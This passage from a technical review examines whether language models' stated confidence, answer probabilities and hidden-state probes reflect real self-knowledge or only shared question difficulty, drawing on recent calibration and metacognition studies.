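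The abstention prompt told the model to be very careful and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A neutral prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions from 72% to 35%, but the difference between verbal and log-probability confidence remained.

It also remained in four models that reason before answering, tested on four question sets that included very hard expert questions. Their verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But log-probability confidence was no longer clearly the better guide to correctness in these models. Verbal confidence was the better guide in four of the seven cases where both signals were available, probably because answer probabilities are less informative once a model has reasoned to an answer.

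Verbal confidence still usually predicted correctness a little better than chance. The models also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination, though the difference ranged from only 3 to 22 percentage points among the four non-reasoning models.

### A simpler explanation for the gap

A positive gap could arise even if verbal confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever it estimated its chance of being right at below 60%, that estimate would predict abstention perfectly. It would still be an imperfect predictor of correctness, because some answers with a 55% chance turn out right and some with an 80% chance turn out wrong.

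To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from verbal confidence whatever log-probability confidence could account for. For each combination of model and questions, a straight-line fit gives

$$\text{verbal confidence}=a+b\times\text{log-probability confidence}+r$$

and the remainder $r$ is the part of verbal confidence that the answer probabilities don't explain. If verbal confidence were an estimate of correctness plus some random error in reporting it, the remainder would be that random error and would predict nothing. If verbal confidence also contained a separate commitment component, the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness.

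The results fit the second pattern. For the ten-phrase ratings, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. When Kumaran instead removed verbal confidence from log-probability confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

This rules out the simple threshold explanation only under two assumptions. The first is that log-probability confidence is a good stand-in for the model's evidence about whether it is right. That seems reasonable for the non-reasoning models, where it was by far the best predictor of correctness, but less so for the reasoning models. The second is that errors in the model's rating don't also affect its later decision.

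The second assumption is harder to defend. Suppose a model overrates any answer on a familiar subject, both when it rates the answer and when it decides whether to show it. The remainder would then predict abstention and not correctness, as observed, but the cause would be the model making the same misjudgement twice, not a separate state of commitment. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. For an evaluator, the consequence is much the same, because in both cases verbal confidence varies for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

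### Looking for the decision inside the model

Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4's hidden states from right after it answered, before it saw the abstention prompt. One predicted whether the answer was right, and the other predicted whether the model would later abstain. At their best layers, the first reached an AUROC of about 0.66 and the second reached 0.94. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.53 and 0.68. So most of the information about whether the model will abstain appears once it has answered, and the hidden states then contain much more information about that decision than about correctness. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern.

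A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses this information, Kumaran changed the hidden states directly, a technique called activation steering. The procedure for Gemma 4 was as follows:

1. Average the hidden states for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence, do the same for the 100 with the lowest, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction from low to high verbal confidence.
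2. Find the corresponding direction for log-probability confidence, and remove it from the first direction.
3. On 200 other questions, add or subtract a vector in the remaining direction at the point where the model is about to choose between showing its answer and abstaining. The vector was 12% as long as the hidden state itself.

Pushing Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because it abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. Something specific to verbal confidence can therefore influence whether the model abstains, although the experiment doesn't show that stating a rating causes the decision.

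The direction specific to log-probability confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so verbal confidence is not the only signal that affects the decision. The steering result comes from a single model. Kumaran did not try to separate the directions for verbal and log-probability confidence in Gemma 3, where they were too similar to separate cleanly.

### Accuracy or consistency

Nobody had trained these models specifically to predict their own accuracy for the experiment. Such training might be expected to make confidence follow correctness. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy and then examined what the models had learned.

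The models predicted their accuracy on each multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered general science and humanities, medicine, and arithmetic. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data. For example, models trained on other medical topics were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this increase may come from a change in method, because the untrained models stated a number in words while the trained ones gave their prediction through a probe. An untrained probe produces arbitrary output, so the researchers had no equivalent measurement from before training.

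To see what the predictions followed, Yax and colleagues computed two quantities from the probabilities that each original model gave to the options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=p(\text{correct option})$$

Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j$$

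Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

The leap-year model shows how much accuracy and consistency can differ. Suppose the question is how many leap years there are from 2097 to 2103, with the options 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only year in the range divisible by 4 is 2100, which is not a leap year, so the correct answer is 0. The model applies its shortcut and gives a probability of 0.97 to the answer 1, and 0.01 to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01. The entropy $H$ is about 0.168, and $\log 4$ is about 1.386, so its consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88.

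| Question | Correct answer | Probabilities for 0, 1, 2, 3 | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leap years from 2093 to 2099 | 1 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Leap years from 2097 to 2103 | 0 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| A question on which the model has no idea | any | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A confidence signal that tracks consistency would be high on the first two questions and low on the third, even though the model is more likely to be right on the third than on the second.

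Yax and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they plotted Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its accuracy on medical questions against its actual accuracy, the curve was U-shaped. Predictions were high where the model was reliably right and also on many questions where it was reliably wrong. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is high because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent.

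On arithmetic, the same model's predictions instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic made predictions about science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Across individual questions, confidence was closer to accuracy on questions similar to the training data and closer to consistency on questions further from it (a correlation of 0.49 with distance).

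Training seems to have taught the models to use a general signal, which is how firmly they favour one answer, and also taught them how well they do on particular kinds of question. The general signal appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while the knowledge of their own performance came later and didn't carry over. An outside observer could have acquired that knowledge from the models' results.

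The probe was at the end of the network, where the model computes its answer probabilities, so it might have picked up consistency only because of its position. The researchers repeated the study with probes in the middle of the network. The predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but they still followed consistency on science and medicine. The close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, as did the relationship with distance, whose correlation fell to 0.07. The finding about consistency is therefore more robust than the finding about distance.

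The study covers only small models answering factual multiple-choice questions without reasoning, but Yax and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect the result. A model has no direct access to the truth, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the two, consistency may be its best general guide to whether an answer is correct. Yax and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence in what they see also follows their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

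### When answer probabilities behave like evidence

Of the signals discussed so far, answer probabilities are most closely related to correctness in models that don't reason first. But a signal can predict correctness without representing the evidence for an answer. For instance, it might combine some relevant evidence with a bias toward the first option. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a theory from neuroscience to test for this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*.

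Statistical decision confidence is the probability that a choice is correct, given the internal evidence behind it. In the standard model, someone must choose between A and B, and the true strength of the evidence for A is $\Delta$. The decision-maker receives a noisy version of it:

$$d=\Delta+\varepsilon$$

If $d$ is positive, the choice is A, and if it is negative, the choice is B. The further $d$ is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be correct.

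Nobody can observe $d$ in a language model. The researchers used the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to the two answers before converting them to probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LD}=\ell_A-\ell_B$$

A difference of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a difference of 2 means A has a probability of about 88%. The same picture always produces the same scores, so the researchers created variation by changing irrelevant details. In one task, the model had to say which of two patches of visual noise had higher contrast. The researchers made many pairs with the same difference in contrast but different random patterns.

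If LD reflects the internal evidence as the theory describes, it should have four signatures:

1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A gets stronger.
2. LD rises as the evidence for A gets stronger.
3. Among pictures of equal objective difficulty, choices with a larger LD (ignoring its sign) are more often correct.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on correct choices and falls on wrong ones. The two lines form a shape called a folded X.

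The fourth signature follows from how errors arise in this theory. When the evidence is strong, only unusually large noise can push $d$ to the wrong side of zero, and it rarely pushes $d$ far past zero. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With weak evidence ($\Delta=0.5$), the average distance of $d$ from zero is 1.01 on correct choices and 0.64 on wrong ones. With strong evidence ($\Delta=2$), it is 2.06 on correct choices and 0.37 on wrong ones.

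Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, showed all four signatures when judging contrast, the size of circles, and whether a shape was round or angular. On the contrast task, LD predicted correctness better than the actual difference in contrast did (AUROC of 0.91 against 0.86). As the evidence got stronger, confidence rose steeply on correct choices and fell on wrong ones. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, except that Gemma 3's confidence on wrong choices stayed flat in the contrast task as the evidence got stronger. The researchers dropped the size task for Gemma 4 because its answers were close to chance.

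The pattern also appeared in a task that depended on memory, which is closer to the questions evaluators usually ask. Qwen compared the populations of 50,000 pairs of cities and was right only 61.8% of the time. As the true difference in population grew, its confidence still rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. Answer probabilities can therefore reflect the evidence a model has even when its accuracy is low.

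In another test, the prompt told Qwen to withhold its contrast judgment if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of the rest were correct. The withheld answers had much lower LD, and the researchers describe the policy as near-optimal because it closely resembled withholding the answers with the lowest LD.

However, 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, far above the 60% threshold in the instructions. Qwen was good at discrimination, meaning it ranked its answers sensibly, but bad at applying a stated probability. The researchers had also chosen 60% because stricter instructions made the model withhold almost everything and looser ones made it withhold almost nothing.

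### Where the folded-X pattern fails

The folded-X pattern did not appear in a harder visual task. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects or whether a scene contained a certain object. The researchers made the questions harder by blurring the images. On correct answers, confidence rose as the images got clearer. On wrong answers, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task and rose somewhat in the fourth, Qwen on the counting task, whereas in a folded-X pattern it would have fallen.

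Kumaran and colleagues call this result inconclusive. The theory predicts a folded X when the experimenter knows what counts as evidence and can vary it in favour of either answer. A larger contrast on the left favours "left", but blur only removes information, without favouring "yes" or "no", and nobody knows how it affects the model's internal evidence. The model may also have used features of the scene that the researchers didn't measure. The third signature was still present, since LD helped predict correctness even after the researchers accounted for blur.

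Their caution is fair, but it limits what the theory can show about complex tasks. If finding the pattern supports the theory but failing to find it doesn't count against it, the test can't refute the theory until someone works out what the evidence is and how the model should combine it. Most questions used to evaluate understanding are more like the scenes than the patches of noise.

Even in the simple tasks, the four signatures don't establish that LD is a probability of being correct. They depend only on how a signal ranks choices, so the raw strength of the evidence would produce them just as a true probability would. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary how reliable the evidence is while keeping its strength the same. If LD were a true probability, a given value would mean the same chance of being right whether the evidence was reliable or unreliable. Good calibration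 doesn't distinguish them either, because it doesn't show what produced the figures.

### Hedging words and internal confidence

Earlier studies usually judged a model's hedges by what people would take them to mean. That may misjudge a model that uses hedges consistently in its own way. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, a user could learn to interpret the word correctly.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of private code in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured internal confidence in a sentence by asking the model the same question again several times and finding how often the new responses contradicted it:

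$$\mathrm{conf}(s)=1-\frac{\text{new responses that contradict } s}{\text{all new responses}}$$

A hedge's internal confidence is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and 10%, 20% and 30% of the new responses contradict them, the internal confidence of "I think" is 0.8.

Within one set of questions, the values were fairly stable. Hedge values taken from one half of the data predicted the confidence of individual sentences in the other half with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the researchers applied values from one set of questions to another, the error rose for every model, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers on one subject could therefore be misled on another.

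Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order on different sets of questions. But much of this agreement arose because Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. One of the smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no such fall. For most models, the presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice of hedge.

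Larger models generally used each hedge more consistently, but the values of their different hedges were closer together. When the researchers told four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the models' hedges became even harder to tell apart.

The study also has the problem that Yax and colleagues identified. It measures internal confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree, so a model whose hedging matched that measure perfectly would still hedge too little when it kept giving the same wrong answer.

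In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) nevertheless found that hedges were better calibrated than stated numbers. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Answer probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedges and stated numbers. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages.

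To score the hedges, Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each expression could suggest. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide, and some people's ranges for the same expression didn't overlap. Interpretations also differed between languages. Japanese speakers, for example, gave lower figures than most others to expressions of high certainty. The calibration of a hedge thus depends partly on the reader, and replacing "likely" with a single number hides this.

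### Random errors and wrong rules

Two of these results seem to conflict. In the contrast and city tasks, confidence was low when the model made errors despite strong evidence. In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, models were often very confident on questions that they reliably got wrong. The two results may involve different kinds of error. The folded-X pattern depends on the model's evidence favoring the correct answer on average, with errors coming from noise. A false belief or a wrong rule makes the evidence itself favor the wrong answer.

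The leap-year model could show both patterns. Suppose it sometimes makes mistakes when dividing long numbers by 4. On ordinary years, it might well have low confidence when it makes these mistakes, and an evaluator might correctly conclude that its answer probabilities reflect its evidence faithfully. But the model would also have high confidence in its wrong answers on century years such as 2100, which is clearly divisible by 4. Its answer probabilities measure how strongly its evidence supports an answer, so they can't reveal that it is using the wrong evidence.

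Low confidence is therefore stronger evidence against understanding than high confidence is for it. If a model's answer probabilities are spread over several options on straightforward uses of a rule, it probably hasn't learned the rule well. If they are concentrated on one option, the model may have learned either the right rule or a wrong one. Verbal confidence is weaker evidence either way, because a low rating may come from general caution and a high one from a readiness to commit to an answer.

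The choice of questions matters because of these two kinds of error. On a test with few reliably wrong answers, confidence that tracks consistency will look almost the same as confidence that tracks accuracy, and both will score well on the usual measures. An evaluator can tell them apart only with questions on which a likely wrong rule gives a definite answer, such as the century years. The average over the whole test can hide the difference, so it helps to look at confidence on those questions separately.

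## Separating self-knowledge from shared question difficulty

A model's confidence can also be accurate because it tracks how hard a question is for language models in general, even if it reflects nothing about what that particular model knows. Most models can name the capital of France, and few can name the winner of an obscure local election. A model that predicts it can answer the first question and not the second will usually be right, but the same predictions would be equally accurate for almost any other model.

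Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 questions. Both get 40 easy questions right and 40 hard ones wrong. A gets ten of the remaining 20 right, and B gets the other ten right. Before answering, each model says whether it can answer each question. Both say yes to the 40 easy questions and to the same ten of the remaining 20. A gets five of those ten right, and B gets the other five right. The table gives the results, which are the same for both models.

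| Questions | Number | "Yes, I can" | Right after "yes" | Right after "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 | 40 | 40 of 40 | – |
| Contested | 20 | 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Hard | 40 | 0 | – | 0 of 40 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Each model is right 90% of the time after "yes" and 10% of the time after "no", which gives an AUROC of 0.9. On the contested questions, each is right half the time whether it said "yes" or "no", so its confidence doesn't predict correctness there and the AUROC is 0.5. Over the whole test, A's statements predict B's results exactly as well as they predict A's own.

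The contested questions matter most for evaluating understanding. If model A has the leap-year rule and model B has only the divide-by-4 shortcut, the year 2100 is a contested question. It looks easy, so both models may say they know the answer. If so, their confidence won't show which one has the rule.

Real models' difficulty judgments can also be informative mainly at the extremes. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. Their accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters of tasks they rated easiest, 59% on the next quarter and 38% on the quarter they rated hardest.

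### Twenty models on one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge beyond shared question difficulty in 20 models from seven developers. They used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, with 421 to 1,000 questions from each. Before a model attempted a question, they asked it for a yes or no. On most benchmarks, they asked whether it could succeed without help such as a Wikipedia passage, the answer options or a worked solution. On every benchmark except the legal one, they also asked models that had succeeded with the help whether they could have succeeded without it.

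The first step was to measure how much the models agreed about which questions were hard. Ordinary correlation understates this agreement because some models say yes much more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions identically, but one says yes to the easiest 50 and the other to the easiest 90. The correlation between their answers is only 0.33. Moran and Whiting instead used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a model says yes when a hidden continuous signal crosses a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the models' hidden signals. For these two models it would be 1.

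Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis to see how much of the variation in confidence a single scale could explain. On the Wikipedia questions, the largest factor accounted for 55% of the variation and the next for 29%. On the general-knowledge exam (MMLU-Pro), the figures were 48% and 17%. They conclude that on knowledge questions the models largely share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their threshold for saying yes.

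This description fits the legal questions less well, since their two largest factors accounted for 36% and 31%. Moran and Whiting suspect that models that almost always or almost never answer yes make the data look more complicated than it is. They treat the factor results for the mathematics and programming questions as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

A single scale also accounted for 68% of the variation in the models' actual performance on the Wikipedia questions. Across those questions, the confidence and performance scales correlated at 0.59. When Moran and Whiting kept only questions that 10% to 90% of models got right and 10% to 90% said they could answer, the correlation fell to 0.23. For predictions on competition mathematics, it fell from 0.21 to zero. Some of this drop is expected, because removing the extremes of two scales weakens almost any correlation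 between them.

### Pairwise calibration

A more direct test is whether, when two models differ in confidence, the more confident one does better. Moran and Whiting call this pairwise calibration. For each question $i$, let $c$ be 1 if a model says yes and 0 if it says no, and let $y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Pairwise calibration is

$$\tau_b\left(c_{A,i}-c_{B,i},\; y_{A,i}-y_{B,i}\right)$$

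where $\tau_b$ is a rank correlation that allows for ties. It is 1 if the differences in confidence and performance always go together and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose, in the invented example, A says yes to ten of the contested questions and B says yes to the other ten. If the model that says yes is always the one that is right, $\tau_b$ is 1. If this happens on 16 of the 20 questions, $\tau_b$ is 0.6. If it happens on ten, $\tau_b$ is 0, even though each model still correctly answers 90% of the questions it says yes to.

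The real averages were 0.037 on the Wikipedia questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. In the invented example, a value of 0.037 would mean that the more confident model was the right one on about 52% of contested questions.

To interpret these figures, Moran and Whiting shuffled the data in two ways. When they shuffled every model's confidence and results independently, pairwise calibration was close to zero, slightly below the real values. They also shuffled each model's questions while keeping every yes or no with its own result, which preserves each model's calibration but removes any difficulty the models share. (In the invented example, this would raise $\tau_b$ to about 0.77.) The real values were well below this second benchmark everywhere except in competition mathematics, so almost all of the models' calibration came from shared difficulty.

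Even the small remaining effect could arise without self-knowledge, because models differ in overall accuracy. A model that declined every question and said it could answer none of them would seem to have self-knowledge. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, pairwise calibration fell to roughly zero on every benchmark except competition mathematics.

The test is coarse because it records only a single yes or no. If one model is 60% sure and another is 95% sure, both may say yes, and the test records the same answer for both. The results are therefore better evidence about what models state than about what information they contain.

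In a smaller test, Moran and Whiting asked one model the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. The average of all the models' single answers predicted that model's success better in six of seven cases. For GPT-4o on competition mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 using the group average and 0.63 using the model's own confidence. But averaging many models reduces noise, so the group could do better even if the individual model had some self-knowledge.

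### Solving the problem in place of judging it

Competition mathematics was an apparent exception, with pairwise calibration averaging 0.072 and exceeding 0.3 for several pairs of models. The effect remained among models of similar accuracy, but Moran and Whiting found that it came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training (median 0.129). Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect.

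The reason was in the text that the models wrote before saying yes or no. The prompt asked only whether the model could solve the problem, with a brief explanation, but reasoning models often solved the problem first and based their answer on how the attempt went. Moran and Whiting counted these cases with a program that looked for five signs:

- phrases such as "therefore" or "which gives"
- mathematical notation
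- words such as "substitute" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

A response counted as an attempted solution if it had at least three of these signs. The researchers had no marked examples to test the program against, but they checked a sample by hand and reported a large difference between the two types of model.

If an evaluator only wants to know which answers to trust, letting the model solve the problem first does no harm. This is much like asking for confidence after the answer, which usually gives better results. But it isn't evidence that the model can judge its ability without attempting the problem, and it takes about as much computation as answering. It also repeats any mistake in the model's method, such as the divide-by-4 shortcut. An evaluator who wants a judgment made in advance therefore needs to read the model's reasoning or limit its length.

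Reasoning training doesn't seem to help models rank questions by how hard they would find them. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), reasoning models scored 68.3% on this task and other models 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the individual questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

### Predictors that work across models

If a model's confidence depends only on how hard a question is for models in general, another model should predict its success equally well. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two models, A and B, that they had trained on different data. To predict A's success on trivia, they trained one predictor starting from A and another starting from B, and both reached an AUROC of 0.863. When they trained predictors of B's success, the one starting from B did better (0.872 against 0.846).

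Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions in many subjects. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence against self-knowledge, but Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so always predicting success would do just as well. AUROC is more informative:

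| Success of | Predicted by Qwen | Predicted by Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen was somewhat better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success, but Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's. Kadavath and colleagues found the same mixed result.

When the predictors also saw the answer, knowledge of the subject mattered more. Qwen, the stronger model, judged Llama's answers better than Llama did itself (AUROC 0.875 versus 0.788).

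Xiao and colleagues then built a generalized correctness model, a single predictor trained on the past results of eight models. They used Qwen3-8B as the predictor and gave it the model's name, the question and the response each time. On average it was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

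The general predictor transferred less well to new kinds of question. On trivia, which it had not trained on, it ranked answers just as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

Much of this success comes from checking the answer, which is weak evidence of whether a model can predict its success before it answers. When the predictors saw only the question, the general one was still about 2 points more accurate than the separate ones. Other models' records therefore help to predict a given model's success, as we would expect if questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

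### Looking only at the questions that divide models

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons over a whole test can hide self-knowledge. They studied Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether that model would answer correctly. Some probes used the model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and others used another model's hidden states for the same question.

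On the full tests, a model's own hidden states usually predicted its success little or no better than another model's did. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's hidden states predict Gemma's success, they will also predict Llama's most of the time. A probe on Gemma could therefore match a probe on Llama at predicting Llama's success, even if each model had information specific to itself.

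To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on disagreement subsets, the questions that exactly one of the two models got right, but trained them on all the questions. A probe trained only on these subsets could have learned to predict when the other model would succeed and then reversed the prediction.

On the factual questions, the probe on the model's own states was now significantly better in all nine combinations of model and question set. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, which seems to be the share of the possible improvement that a model's own states provide:

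$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}$$

The differences in AUROC itself are small. In a version of the analysis that also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the differences for the three original models were mostly between 0.015 and 0.034. Gemma's advantage on trivia was 0.034, or 6.8% of the possible improvement, which implies an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best alternative. The advantage is fairly consistent but would have little practical use on these questions. The 32-billion-parameter model also had an advantage on two of the three factual sets.

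In mathematics, a model's own states gave no better predictions than other models' states. On the grade-school problems, the other models' states mostly predicted better, although those disagreement subsets contained only 142 to 216 questions.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on which facts a model happens to recall, while difficulty in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, where models are thought to retrieve facts.

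One alternative explanation is that questions near the limit of a model's ability affect its hidden states in a way that favours its own probe. Ashuach and colleagues reply that this should lower both probes' scores equally, whereas the other model's probe dropped further. Their reply is not decisive, because the disagreement subset contains only questions on which the other model's success is a misleading guide to the first model's. But this can mislead the other model's probe only if that model's hidden states contain information about its own success, which is a form of the model-specific information in dispute.

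### Why statements and probes can differ

Moran and Whiting found no self-knowledge in models' statements, while Ashuach and colleagues found a little in hidden states. Both findings can be right, because a model's hidden states may contain information that doesn't appear in the model's statements.

Probes often predict correctness better than stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the two on the same reasoning and found that the probe did better on every measure. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that probes did better in all three of its subject areas.

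Miao and Ungar (2026) offer an explanation for the difference in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04, so the model seems to represent its chance of success and its stated confidence largely separately.

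The similarity between the two directions also depended on the wording of the request. Using another method, Miao and Ungar found that it reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Pushing the model's hidden states along the confidence direction changed the confidence it stated. However, these geometric results come from a small model, and directions at right angles don't by themselves show that the two quantities are unrelated across questions.

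A probe's advantage over stated confidence also doesn't prove self-knowledge. The probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of graded answers, while the model usually states its confidence without any such record. The probe may also just detect shared question difficulty better.

Researchers have partly addressed this by comparing a model's success on problems with how hard people find them. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on hidden states recorded before the model answered competition mathematics problems. The probes predicted human difficulty well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). Probes trained on the model's success still predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. This shows that the probes were not just detecting how hard people find a problem, but they could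 still have been detecting how hard it is for language models in general.

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort increased. Success after a long chain of thought may depend on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its hidden states.

### A test that could decide between the views

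A useful property of disagreement subsets is that one model's right answers are exactly the other's wrong ones. If a ranking of the questions predicts A's success with an AUROC of 0.6, the same ranking predicts B's with 0.4:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_A(s)+\mathrm{AUROC}_B(s)=1$$

If both models' confidence follows the same ranking $s$, their AUROCs must average 0.5. An average reliably above 0.5 would show that their confidence reflects more than shared difficulty.

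An average of 0.5 would count against self-knowledge only if the models really differed in their ability to answer the chosen questions. With one attempt per question, two equally able models may disagree by luck. A better test would sample many answers to each question from both models, then choose questions that one model usually gets right and the other usually gets wrong.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, have a way of estimating how much there is to know. They measure the correlation $r$ between a model's results and the average of other models' results, and divide it by $c$, the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. The model-specific share of the variation is

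$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

For accuracy across exam subjects, the share was only about 0.04. A model might therefore show no self-knowledge on such a test because almost nothing about its accuracy was specific to it. Models could differ more on single questions, since averaging over a subject hides those differences.

An average above 0.5 could still come from a record of past performance, so the test needs an outside predictor with access to the same record. *Looking Inward* (2024) suggests also checking whether a model trained to predict its own success can still do so on very different questions, where patterns from the training questions are unlikely to help.

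The outside predictor should also resemble the model closely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. Using two models with the same design but different training data, like those Kadavath and colleagues used, would reduce this problem.

With these controls, an evaluator could collect graded stated confidence before the model attempts each question, block any attempt to solve it, and train probes on the same models. The possible views predict different results on the contested questions:

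| View | Stated confidence, averaged over both models | Probe on the model's own states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models have only shared difficulty | AUROC of 0.5 | No better than the outside predictor |
| Models have self-knowledge but don't state it | AUROC of 0.5 | Better than the outside predictor |
| Models have self-knowledge and state it | Above 0.5 and better than the outside predictor | Better than the outside predictor |

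Current evidence weakly suggests that a model's hidden states contain some information about whether it remembers a particular fact, and that its stated confidence does not convey this information. In mathematics, a model's confidence may show only that a problem looks easy to models in general. This reading is tentative because the evidence about stated confidence and the evidence from probes of hidden states come from different models and questions. If it is correct, confidence is less specific to the model in mathematics than in factual recall, even though mathematics is closer to understanding in the sense of being able to use a rule.

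## How training, reasoning and scoring rules change calibration

Developers can change a model's calibration without changing what it knows, and they can make a model more accurate but worse calibrated. The same model can also appear better or worse calibrated depending on whether it reasons before answering and how the evaluator scores its answers. Good calibration may therefore result from the training method or the test rather than from understanding the subject.

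### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

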